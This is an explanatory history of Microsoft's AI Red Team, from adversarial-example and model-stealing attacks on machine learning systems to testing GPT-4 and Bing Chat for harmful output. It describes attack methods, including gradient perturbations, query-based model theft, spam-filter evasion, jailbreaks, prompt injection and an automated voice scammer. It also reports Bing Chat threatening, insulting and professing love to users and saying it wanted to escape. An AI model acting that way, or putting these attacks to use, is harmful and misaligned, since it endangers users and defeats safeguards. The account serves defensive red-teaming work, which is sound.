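# Microsoft's AI Red Team: from security testing to responsible AI harms

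## The first years: testing machine learning systems for security flaws (2018 to 2021)

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI models and products before release, started in 2018 as a computer-security team. After 2022 it also began testing for harmful output, such as hate speech, stereotyping and bad advice to people in distress. The change matters because a chatbot can hurt someone without a security breach, and a team that looks only for breaches will miss that harm.

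Red teaming means testing a system by acting as the people who might attack it or make it fail. Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a feature Microsoft published in July 2024, traces the name to the Cold War, when the US Defense Department ran exercises in which a red team acted as the Soviets and a blue team as the US and its allies. The idea spread a few decades ago to computer security, where a red team breaks into its employer's systems by any route a real intruder might use, so that colleagues can fix the weaknesses. Microsoft had a red team for its cloud services years before it had one for AI. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) describes a strategy called Assume Breach, in which the defenders plan as if an intruder has already got in.

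The other ingredient came from universities and research labs. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models, and its best-known example is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the pixels by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier that had recognised the panda now took it for a gibbon. Their method turns training on its head. Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $J$, a number for how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image $x$ to raise the loss for the correct label $y$, moving every pixel by the same tiny step $\epsilon$ in whichever direction makes things worse:

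$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Adding $\eta$ to the image gives the altered version. For the panda, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Such a small step works because the changes add up across many pixels. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, they can together shift the model's score by $\epsilon m n$, and $n$ is very large for a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. They also made a simple classifier of handwritten digits fail 99.9% of the time, using a larger step that still left the digits easy for people to read. Security specialists call this kind of manipulation an evasion attack because its usual purpose is to get something past a filter.

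### A very small team

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded the AI Red Team in 2018 and staffed it with cybersecurity experts, as was traditional. Years later, in the SC Media commentary *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar described its mandate as using any means necessary to make AI systems fail. In practice, the team looked for conventional security flaws and ran evasion attacks on classical models, which sort, score or predict rather than write text. The commentary also recalls that industry was indifferent to the panda adversarial example, which it dates to 2016, two years late.

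Microsoft's later accounts all give 2018 as the founding date, but comments from people at the company at the time suggest that the team started smaller and under a different name. Hyrum Anderson, a machine learning researcher who joined around the end of 2019 to help lead the work, described it on Microsoft's *Security Unlocked* podcast (2021) as a startup inside Microsoft that Siva Kumar had been championing for several years. Anderson said of the early days, "I was the red team." The group was called Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning, after Microsoft's cloud platform. One half was the red team, and the other half built defences. The first years therefore look more like a campaign by a few people than the work of a department, which helps explain why they had to prove they were needed.

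### The cloud-service operation

They proved it on an internal Azure service that used machine learning to decide which hardware should handle customers' requests for computing power. Anderson had no background in breaking into networks and, by the podcast's account, went along with the conventional Azure red team, telling its members how to recognize a machine learning model. The red team found the model, Anderson worked out how to break it, and the red team completed the attack.

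The *Case Studies Page* of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that catalogues hacking techniques, gives a fuller account of what is very probably the same exercise. The team gathered information about the model, then used a valid account to get the model file and its training data. With these, it could search on its own machines for requests that the model would misjudge. The requests that worked made the service place virtual machines (the simulated computers that cloud customers rent) where an attacker wanted them. An attacker could then share hardware with other customers and use so much of its capacity that their service slowed down or stopped. Engineers call this a noisy neighbour attack.

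Public accounts do not settle whether the team ever tried the attack on the live service. Siva Kumar said in 2023 that the team built and attacked an offline copy to avoid putting real customers at risk. SoS-VO's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, a summary of a talk Anderson gave in early 2021, also describes an offline version. The MITRE record adds a last step in which the team replayed its requests online through an exposed interface. This may have been a test installation with no customers on it. Credit for the work has also shifted, from the Azure Red Team and the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team on MITRE's page to "the Microsoft AI Red Team" in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities.

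Siva Kumar, the team's founder, recalls that findings like this one ended the argument inside Microsoft over whether an AI red team was worth having. Only his account supports this, but it is easy to believe. Misclassifying a picture of a panda does a cloud business no harm, but any manager at Microsoft would understand, even without knowing machine learning, why it was a problem that a paying customer could use a model to degrade the service of other paying customers.

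Anderson (2021) wrote in the abstract of that talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, that access control and permissions "remain the most significant element" in protecting machine learning systems. The Azure exercise supports this because the search for bad inputs could start only once an ordinary account had provided a route to the model file.

### What the team published

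Siva Kumar decided early on to give the work away, and four publications came out between 2019 and 2021.

The first was a list of the ways machine learning systems fail, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written jointly with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society for engineers, lawyers and policymakers. It lists eleven intentional failures, in which somebody attacks the system, and six unintended ones. For each attack, it records whether confidentiality, integrity or availability (the standard trio of computer security) was compromised, how much the attacker needed to know, and whether the attacker overstepped any permission. Seven of the eleven attacks overstep none. For example, an attacker can steal a model by sending it queries, as any user is allowed to do. In one case cited in the paper, researchers copied a credit-risk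 model with 1,150 queries in ten minutes.

According to the people who wrote it, the list led Microsoft to change its development process so that engineers building machine learning systems had to work through the possible threats before deployment, and it gave incident responders a standard scale for rating the flaws.

The six unintended failures are the interesting part in hindsight, because they have no attacker in them. Siva Kumar and colleagues defined them as cases where a system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That already concedes that a system can do harm with no enemy around, an idea the team's later work leans on heavily. But look at what is on the list:

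- reward hacking, where a system trained by rewards scores well without doing what its designers wanted
- side effects, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase on its way across the room
- distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training
- natural adversarial examples, meaning unaltered inputs that happen to fool the model
- common corruptions, such as fog or noise in an image
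- testing under unrealistic conditions

All six are malfunctions labeled "Safety of the system", and none involves a system that insults people, stereotypes them or gives a distressed person bad advice.

The thinking of Siva Kumar and colleagues shows most clearly in how they classified Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting abusive messages. They listed it as a case of poisoning, an attack in which someone contaminates the data a model learns from, and said that it compromised the system's integrity. This is a fair description, since users did set out to corrupt the bot, but it treats the abuse as a symptom of the attack and leaves out the people who had to read it. The taxonomy went beyond security by including failures that involved no attacker, but it still counted only the kinds of damage that security is concerned with.

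Microsoft and MITRE then released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix on 22 October 2020, with contributions from eleven organisations, including IBM and NVIDIA. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used table of hackers' tactics, so that security analysts would not have to learn a new scheme. The matrix reflects the view, stated in Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), that "securing ML systems is an infosec problem", meaning one for information security staff. It covered techniques that Microsoft and MITRE had found to work against systems in actual use. They noted that real attackers combined these with older methods such as phishing. In one of the matrix's case studies, the Azure Red Team used the panda trick on a new Microsoft product, making invisible changes to an image until the product misread it.

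To show the need for this work, Microsoft reported that 25 of 28 organisations it had surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In a talk a few months later, Anderson said that "almost 90%" of corporations and government bodies were unequipped. That figure almost certainly comes from the same 28 organisations, though the wording suggests a much bigger finding. The matrix survives as MITRE ATLAS, and MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) lists Microsoft among the contributors to a phase of work that ended with the April 2026 updates.

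Microsoft publicly released Counterfit, a tool for automating attacks on models, on 3 May 2021. The original release post bears that date, and a Microsoft podcast from the following month, *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, confirms it. Microsoft's August 2023 account of the team, however, says the company created and open-sourced the tool in 2020. Will Pearce, then the AI red team lead, said on the podcast that Counterfit grew out of scripts Pearce had written for personal use after joining Microsoft about nine months earlier, so some of the code may date from 2020.

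Counterfit let testers use one set of typed commands to run published attack algorithms against models working on text, images or other data. Pearce's best example of such an attack predates the tool. A commercial spam filter was leaking its scores in email headers. Pearce and a colleague sent it the Enron emails, a large public collection, and trained a copy of the filter on the scores. They then used the copy to find which words helped or hurt an email's chances of getting through. The attack took about fifteen files of code, and Counterfit was meant to make such attacks routine. Asked how the tool helped to stop a thief from doing the same, Pearce laughed and said that it didn't, as it was for offence. In 2023 MITRE built Counterfit into its own tool, and Microsoft later wrote a separate one, PyRIT, for generative AI.

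The last of the four, an AI security risk assessment framework, appeared on 9 December 2021. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) presents it as a way for organisations to audit themselves. It gives a threat and a recommended practice for each stage from collecting data to deploying a model, along with advice on backups and recovery. Anderson's lesson was now part of Microsoft's official guidance, which warned that relying too much on academic adversarial machine learning "oversimplifies the problem in practice". An update to Counterfit on the same day added tests with common corruptions, one of the six unintended failures, though these still tested whether the model would misread its input.

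### The other side of the company

Microsoft had separate rules and staff for dealing with harm to the people using a system. Its six AI principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. An internal group called Aether (AI Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) researches these issues and advises engineers on them. The Office of Responsible AI sets company rules on AI and reviews sensitive uses. The Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft updated in June 2022, turns the principles into requirements for product teams. The red team's work fell mainly under privacy and security, with a small part under reliability and safety.

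In June 2021, Anderson divided the risks of machine learning into three kinds. The first was accuracy, such as whether a translation service works in every language. The second was ethics and fairness, such as whether a face detector works better for some people than for others. The third was deliberate attack, of which Anderson said, "this final piece of risk is security, and that's how we're focused". The group worked with others across Microsoft on the first two.

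Members of Aether's security workstream commented on the failure-modes taxonomy, and Anderson's group used the committee to spread its advice through the company. The red team had also encountered offensive output by then. Pearce mentioned in passing that testers could make language models "say racist things or impolite things", as another example of forcing a model to produce output it shouldn't. The remark came between a trick for altering the amount on an expense receipt and a discussion of the personal data that could be extracted from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time.

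People outside the red team did study such output as a harm in itself. Forough Poursabzi, a senior program manager at Aether, led researchers from around the company in asking whether generative systems could be harmful, through misuse or through faults that training and evaluation had missed. Ray says red teams had not had to deal with that kind of question before. Ray also places these studies "at the same time" as the red team's founding in 2018, which is probably imprecise, since Microsoft had little generative AI to study that early.

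## GPT-4, Bing Chat and the joining of two testing groups (2022 to 2023)

The AI Red Team got access to GPT-4, a large language model from Microsoft's partner OpenAI, in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Siva Kumar recalled in SC Media in April 2025 that "the tooling, taxonomy and processes we had built did not work" on it, and that the team had to start again. Counterfit's attacks did not suit GPT-4 because they were designed to make a model give a wrong answer, and a request for a poem or for comfort after a death has no right answer. The team's list of failures also had no entry for a chatbot that insults people.

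Siva Kumar said the team had to rethink what an attack is, who the attacker is and what impact the attack has. An attack could now be a few typed sentences. The attackers still included criminals and hostile states, but also "kids with a creative potty mouth" and adults with plenty of malice and little technical skill. The impact could be a recipe for spreading botulinum toxin through the air, or bad medical advice to somebody who had turned to a chatbot in distress. A person in distress isn't attacking anything, so that last case fits this scheme badly, and the team later stopped assuming there was an attacker. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team's own account of its work, uses "actor" for the person a tester imitates, who may be a scammer or a typical chatbot user.

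Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe a slower change than Siva Kumar does. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security. Over the next few years, its operations (individual red-teaming projects) increasingly tested for harmful content, while the team kept looking for ways to steal data and passwords. The two accounts are compatible, because a new model can make old tools useless immediately, while security engineers need longer to learn to test for something else.

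Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) dates the company's first work on GPT-4 to the late summer of 2022. Testers worked with OpenAI on the model without extra safeguards. They tried to make it produce harmful responses, find ways to misuse it and learn what it could and couldn't do. It is less clear who they were. In August 2023 Microsoft credited the red teaming of the base model to "RAI experts" (specialists in responsible AI) and didn't mention the security side. So the first people at Microsoft to test GPT-4 for harmful output may well have come from outside Siva Kumar's original team.

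### The two groups join

The second group was most likely Poursabzi's researchers at Aether, who were already studying harmful output. According to Ray, the groups "quickly realized they'd be stronger together" and formed a broader red team, which brought in a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. Siva Kumar, however, said in August 2023 that it had taken time to make the case for a team with both missions.

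Nobody at Microsoft seems to have said when the two groups joined. If GPT-4 was the trigger, they joined after the late summer of 2022. They were clearly working together by August 2023, when Microsoft called AI red teaming "an umbrella term for probing both security and RAI outcomes" and listed Poursabzi among the contributors to that statement.

The two groups also may not have fully merged. Ray still placed Poursabzi on the Aether team in July 2024, long after the groups began working together, which suggests that people from different departments tested the same products together but kept their old jobs. Microsoft's descriptions also differ on whether security testing was part of the responsible AI work or the other way around. In August 2023 the company called security red teaming one part of a larger responsible AI effort. A year later Ray described a single AI Red Team with an expanded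 scope.

Accounts of how the groups joined don't mention the Office of Responsible AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues, however, write that the red team works closely with the Office to define categories of harmful content under the Responsible AI Standard. The accounts probably differ because Aether and the Office have different functions. Aether's researchers study what a new system might do to people, while the Office decides what the company will count as a harm. The published accounts never discuss the two together, so a reader of only one would get the wrong idea of who the red team's partner was.

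### From a finding to a release

If a tester gets one of Microsoft's assistants to write something demeaning about an ethnic group, the finding falls under hateful content, which is already a category in the Standard. But some findings have no category yet. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of models that have become unusually persuasive, and write that in such cases the red team helps define the new harm as well as look for it.

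The finding then goes to the Responsible AI Measurement Team, which, according to Ray, works out how serious the problem is, since one demeaning answer shows that the product can fail but not how often. Microsoft calls this process of finding a risk, estimating how common it is and reducing it "map, measure and manage". The product team does most of the work of reducing the risk, for instance by adding a filter or rewriting the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. The red team's job ends with identifying the risk, and Bullwinkel and colleagues state explicitly that the product teams have the resources to fix it.

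People outside the red team again decide whether a product is released. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) describes a review in which senior experts look at a product team's measurements and fixes before launch and can demand more. Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* confirms that the red team's results are part of the evidence. Microsoft also set up a Sensitive Uses programme in 2017. Employees must refer a project to it if the project could foreseeably affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The programme received 300 submissions in 2023, a third of all those since 2019, and nearly 70% of the 2023 cases involved generative AI.

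OpenAI's most capable models also go through a joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described that October in answers to questions from the UK government. The two companies established the board's procedures in 2021. Once a model passes agreed capability thresholds, the board reviews it before its first release or before a company builds it into a product. Microsoft then reviews the finished product separately.

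Splitting the work this way makes sense because testers who don't have to repair what they break have no motive to play it down. But they also can't make anyone act on their findings, and none of these descriptions includes a red team veto over a launch. Most of the descriptions also date from after the first big test of the arrangement, the release of Bing Chat in February 2023. Microsoft formalized its requirements for generative AI during that year.

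### Bing Chat

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot inside its search engine, as "the new Bing". GeekWire reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had just confirmed the chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4 all along.

Microsoft said in August 2023 that dozens of security and responsible AI experts had spent hundreds of hours probing Bing Chat before its release, in addition to the earlier work on the base model. They tested the entire search experience, because an application can fail in ways that the model inside it does not, and they looked for harmful answers to regular users as well as for break-ins. If the hundreds of hours are a total, the effort was smaller than it sounds, because at least two dozen people shared fewer than a thousand hours, or at most about a working week each on average.

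Microsoft also built a way to estimate how often harm occurred. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and a second chatbot acted them out with Bing, playing the user. GPT-4 then labelled the results, following guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those used by expert linguists and refined until the model's labels largely agreed with people's. Automating this work helps because no human team can read enough conversations to produce a reliable rate. However, the method only covers the kinds of conversation that somebody thought to write a template for.

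Real users soon had other kinds of conversations with Bing Chat. In *Bing*, Willison (2023) collected examples on 15 February, about a week after the launch. In one, the chatbot told a user, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". The most famous exchange was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape from the search engine, declared its love for Roose and told him his marriage was unhappy.

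Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, each consisting of one question and one reply, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. It also set a daily cap, and later loosened both limits, according to Neowin. In April Microsoft explained that very long sessions could make the chatbot repetitive, unhelpful or "inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone", a mild description for replies that had included a threat. The company called this conversational drift and said it had learned of the problem during the preview, when the public was using the chatbot. Its August statement lists limits on drift among the remedies for failures that red teaming finds. That may be true, since testers kept working after the launch, but it credits the red team with a lesson that Microsoft had earlier attributed to the preview.

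The Decoder's *Microsoft explains how it's Red Teaming GPT-4 and other AI models* found it odd that Microsoft should cite Bing Chat, "of all things", as an example of extensive red teaming, given that the product had abused its users. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had already told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab", as Fortune (2023) reported. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, made a similar argument in an interview quoted in an article reposted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre. He said that Microsoft had held the product back to build a "safety harness", but that aligning a model with the world has to happen in the world. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* objects to testing models on the public because it turns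 customers into test subjects.

The executives are only partly right. A few dozen testers will not anticipate all of the millions of different conversations users will have, but "impossible" is too strong, because a long conversation is very easy to try. Microsoft could also have launched with a simple five-turn limit and relaxed it later. The failure fell within the team's new remit, too. Microsoft could blame Tay's failure in 2016 on users who had set out to corrupt it, but Bing Chat could become hostile to people who only wanted to argue about a fact.

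It is unknown whether the testers missed the behaviour or reported it and managers launched anyway. Microsoft has described the testing at length but said very little about what it found. The episode therefore reflects badly on the company's release process, but much less clearly on the red team.

### India and the Deployment Safety Board

The strongest evidence against the "impossible to discover" defence comes from India, where Microsoft had been testing a Bing chatbot with the public well before the launch. Willison (2023), in *Items tagged bing*, points to a complaint that a user there posted on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. The chatbot had called the user ignorant or stubborn, rejected all feedback and said, "I am perfect and superior." The complaint described the same hostility that made headlines in February, and it was on Microsoft's own website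 for more than two months before the launch. However, one forum post is easy to overlook, and it is unclear whether anyone on the red team saw it.

Microsoft said at the time, as Semafor reported, that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, and that what it learned had informed the new Bing. That explanation was incomplete. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4 and later confirmed that they had.

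Microsoft also seems to have run the tests without approval from the joint Deployment Safety Board. Madhyamam, summarising an April 2026 magazine investigation based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, reports that Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of separate reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, also says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. It says that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. The account is probably right, because two sets of reporters reached the same conclusion about India and Microsoft has conceded the part about the model.

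In its October 2023 reply to the UK government, Microsoft said it had set up the board's procedures "well ahead of regulation" and had used them on GPT-4. Both statements can be true even if the board played no part when members of the public first used the model. Such a review protects people only if nobody can release the system to them before the review takes place.

The evidence that OpenAI directly warned Microsoft about the February launch is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down. Several articles, including TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, repeated the story, but all of them rely on that one report, which cited unnamed sources. According to Neowin, OpenAI feared that an unfinished GPT-4 would produce odd answers. If OpenAI did give this warning, it predicted a problem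 that Scott thought nobody could discover in the laboratory.

### The Ethics and Society layoff

In March 2023, a month after the launch, Microsoft laid off its entire Ethics and Society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. Platformer first reported the team's layoff in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Current and former employees told Platformer that the company now had no dedicated team to tie its AI principles closely to product design. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI.

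The team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to 80 Level, which relayed Platformer's details. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them to other parts of the company and left about seven. A vice president assured those who remained that the team was "evolving", but five months later they learned on a Zoom call that it had been eliminated. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) quotes the company's farewell, which praised the team's "trailblazing work".

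Microsoft maintained that its overall investment in responsible AI was growing, and its later figures give this some support. It counted 350 people in its "responsible AI community" in mid-2023 and over 400 by the end of the year, although a community is a looser grouping than a team. The layoff matters to the red team's story mainly because Ethics and Society worked to keep harm out of products while designers could still change them easily, whereas red teamers usually arrive once there is something to attack. Microsoft cut the group back in the same months that it was widening its search for harmful output.

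### Promises of independent testing

In July 2023, Microsoft joined other leading AI companies in making voluntary AI safety commitments at the White House, and added some of its own. The commitment most relevant to the red team was that every high-risk AI system would go through independent red teaming before deployment.

In its October 2023 reply to the UK government, Microsoft said that its own AI Red Team would do the independent testing of generative products. Microsoft considered the team independent because it belonged neither to the product groups nor to the groups behind the base models. This separation has some value, because product managers with a launch date to meet are poor judges of their own product. But the testers and the product managers still work for the same company, and Microsoft decides which of its products count as high-risk.

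The commitment on outside testers was narrower, covering new and highly capable foundation models that Microsoft might train itself. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. Microsoft was "building out" the capacity to arrange such tests in October 2023 and was still doing so in May 2024.

Microsoft had by then let outsiders test at least one product. NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources and had no stake in the result, tried to get Microsoft's image generator Designer to illustrate well-known false stories about politics and elections. Of the 275 images, 12% contained problematic content. Microsoft improved its filters and instructions, reran the prompts that had caused trouble and reported that the figure had fallen to 3.6%. Microsoft already knew about those prompts when it made the fixes, so the second figure probably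 overstates how well Designer would handle new ones.

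## What testing for responsible AI harms involves

Microsoft wrote its August 2023 statement on AI red teaming for security professionals, and much of it covers how testing chatbots differs from the work they already knew. Testers have to consider ordinary users as well as attackers. The same input can also give different outputs, so a prompt that causes no trouble on the first try may cause trouble on the second, whereas a conventional exploit keeps working until someone changes the software. Microsoft therefore has its testers make several rounds of attempts within one operation.

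AI products also change faster than other software. Developers can alter a chatbot's behaviour by rewriting its standing instructions, so a test that found no problems may soon be out of date. Each fix usually solves only part of a problem, so Microsoft recommends using several at once.

A stolen password is clearly a bad thing, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues added this difference in January 2025, and it is probably the hardest one for a security engineer to get used to. Because of it, testers need detailed written rules covering a wide range of situations.

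### How the team plans a test and describes a finding

When planning an operation, the team first chooses an impact that would matter in the real world, then works out how somebody could cause it. Testers consider what the system can do and where people will use it. For instance, a small model may not understand encoded instructions, so there is little point in testing whether such instructions get past its safeguards. A language model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with a short story.

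The team seldom needs attacks that compute gradients, like the one behind the panda picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well, and sometimes better. Gradient attacks take a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model. Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media that the team had scanned forums where people trade jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. The team found no algorithmically generated jailbreaks there.

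Testers describe what they find under five headings. The system is whatever they tested, and the actor is the person they imitated. Tactics are the stages of an attack and techniques are the methods used at each stage, which the team matches to MITRE's catalogues where it can. The weakness is the fault that let the attack succeed, and the impact is the resulting damage. Here is the scheme applied to two of the team's published cases, one about security and one about harm to a user:

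| | Video application | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| System | An application that processes video with generative AI | A chatbot built on a large language model |
| Actor | An attacker | A user in distress |
| Tactics and techniques | Scan the application's services, get in through a doctored video file, gain higher privileges | Use the model normally and role-play a distressed person over several turns |
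| Weakness | An outdated component | Improper safety training |
| Impact | Access that the attacker should not have | Possible harm to the user's mental health |

The outdated component was FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. The old version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch things the attacker cannot reach directly, such as files on a company's internal network. The engineers responsible installed a secure version and isolated it from the network. The flaw had nothing to do with AI, and a competent tester could have found it in any video service that used the old version.

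The scheme fits the chatbot case less well. "Improper safety training" adds little to the observation that the model behaved badly. Bullwinkel and colleagues also list the role-play under "Defense Evasion", a hacking term for slipping past safeguards, even though the user being played is grieving, not attacking the system. The scheme has no heading for how often a failure happens, which matters a great deal for a chatbot but little for a flaw like the one in FFmpeg.

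### The secretary and the boss

In another operation, the team tested a text-to-image generator for gender bias. The actor was an average user. Testers wrote prompts that described people in common situations without giving anyone's gender. One prompt described a standing secretary talking to a seated boss in a conference room. The testers ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand. They recorded the weakness as model bias and the impact as content that may worsen stereotypes.

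The red team needed many images because one picture of a female secretary and a male boss can't demonstrate the harm. Many real offices look like that, and the harm lies in the pattern across images. A security flaw, by contrast, can be proved with one successful break-in.

Bullwinkel and colleagues printed four of the images as representative but gave no counts and didn't say what result would have been acceptable. It would be defensible to require that half of the secretaries be men, or that the images match a workforce in which most secretaries are women. Looking at more images won't settle which rule to use, so somebody has to choose one and write it down. Labelling the images also takes judgement, because an invented person has no gender apart from their appearance, and the labeller has to go by cues like hair and clothes.

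### What 50 tries can establish

Repeated sampling also matters when a single bad output would be enough to cause harm. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne said in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that the same attack on an AI system might work 1, 10 or 90 times in 100 tries.

Suppose that a prompt produces a harmful reply 2% of the time. A tester who tries it once will almost certainly see nothing wrong. If the tries are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ tries, when the failure rate is $p$, is

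$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a prompt has a 2% chance of exposing a problem on each try, a tester who sends it 50 times has a $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, chance of catching the problem. The tester would need 149 tries to have a 95% chance.

Suppose all 50 replies are fine. The failure rate could still be as high as about 5.8% at 95% confidence, because at that rate 50 tries would produce no failures one time in twenty ($0.942^{50} \approx 0.05$). If a million people sent the same prompt, up to about 58,000 could get harmful replies. Lowering the upper limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tries with no failures.

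If a model fails once in 50 tries, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%, so the failure could be a rare accident or a sign of a serious defect. One bad reply is enough to show that a harm can occur, but testers need many more replies to estimate how often it does.

Repeating a prompt more times doesn't fully solve this, because even 3,000 tries give the failure rate for only one prompt. Red teamers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, so their success rate isn't the failure rate the public will experience. Estimating the failure rate for the whole product requires a sample that resembles real use, which is a good reason for Microsoft to leave that estimate to its measurement team.

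The risk from a given failure rate also depends on who is using the product. An attacker can keep trying, so a 2% success rate means they need only a little patience. An ordinary user may have just one conversation, so the damage depends on the rate and on how many people use the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when a benign user triggers it by accident than when somebody deliberately extracts it. That seems right for a racist insult, since someone who worked to get one presumably wanted it. It is much less convincing for weapons instructions, because the people who seek them out are the ones to worry about.

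### Why a benchmark is not enough

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a way of scoring the replies. Benchmarks are better than red teaming for comparing models, because every model gets the same prompts, and they need much less human effort. Other teams at Microsoft run benchmarks such as DecodingTrust and Toxigen. But a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already defined, and it can't cover every setting where people will use a model.

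The red team's work on scams uncovered a risk that a benchmark would have missed. Testers wanted to know whether a leading language model could talk people into risky behaviour. They got it to accept the task, told it about persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it a proof of concept and report no trial on real people, so it shows that a criminal could build such a system, but not how many people it would fool. The researchers see such findings as a source of new benchmarks, and somebody could now write one for this kind of persuasion.

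### Writing down what counts as harm

The team tested scenarios in which a distressed user had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice, or expressed an intention to self-harm. A reply that is kind to the bereaved user could be dangerous to the one considering self-harm, so testers could not rely on a general instruction to be supportive when deciding which replies to report.

The team therefore began writing guidelines with colleagues at Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines have three main parts:

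- **Scenario:** the information that testers need to produce the relevant behaviour.
- **System behaviours:** examples that help testers tell acceptable replies from risky ones in each area of harm.
- **Impact on the user:** the harms that could follow, separated by severity.

The examples probably matter most, because two testers can agree that a chatbot should be sensitive but disagree about whether a particular reply is. The guidelines were unfinished in January 2025, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how well the chatbots did.

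Microsoft has since written firmer rules for its products. Its 2026 transparency report describes a new Sensitive Interactions Policy for AI systems that hold open-ended conversations, remember users and adapt to them. The policy requires techniques to prevent human-like behaviour and sets boundaries to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. If a chatbot declared its love for a user, as Bing Chat did to a newspaper columnist in 2023, a tester could probably now report the reply as a breach of a specific rule. In 2026 Microsoft also released ASSERT, a framework that turns written descriptions of how a system should behave into tests that a computer can run.

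### Severity and the bug bar

Microsoft's Security Response Center sorts reports of security flaws, including those from outside researchers, using a public rating scale called the bug bar. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a machine learning supplement to the scale, based on the failure-modes taxonomy published the same month. The supplement covers the taxonomy's deliberate attacks but not its unintended failures.

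In August 2023, Microsoft was telling security professionals that red teaming now included harmful content, but its scale for rating the severity of vulnerabilities still focused on security. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) added categories for manipulating a model's replies, tampering with its training and inferring confidential information from it. Severity depended largely on whether anyone besides the attacker was affected. If only the attacker saw a manipulated reply, the report was out of scope, although Microsoft encouraged researchers to send it to the product's feedback channel.

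This makes sense for security, since a person who tricks a chatbot into insulting them has attacked nobody else. But it doesn't apply to responsible AI harms. A distressed user both writes the messages and reads the replies, so the person who triggers the harm also suffers it.

In July 2024, Andrew Paverd of Microsoft told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that the bug bar still focused on security, but that the plan was to think more broadly. Microsoft later added a section on content, which has 11 categories, including hate speech, self-harm, election integrity and fairness.

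The bug bar rates security flaws by severity but classifies content reports only as in or out of scope, "without severity ratings". For example, in prompt injection, a model wrongly obeys instructions hidden in text or files. Microsoft rates the flaw Critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data without the victim doing anything, and Important if the victim has to click on something first. Staff assessing content reports consider the context, including how detailed the reply was and whether the information was already available, but the published scale can't rank a reply that encourages suicide above one that contains a swear word.

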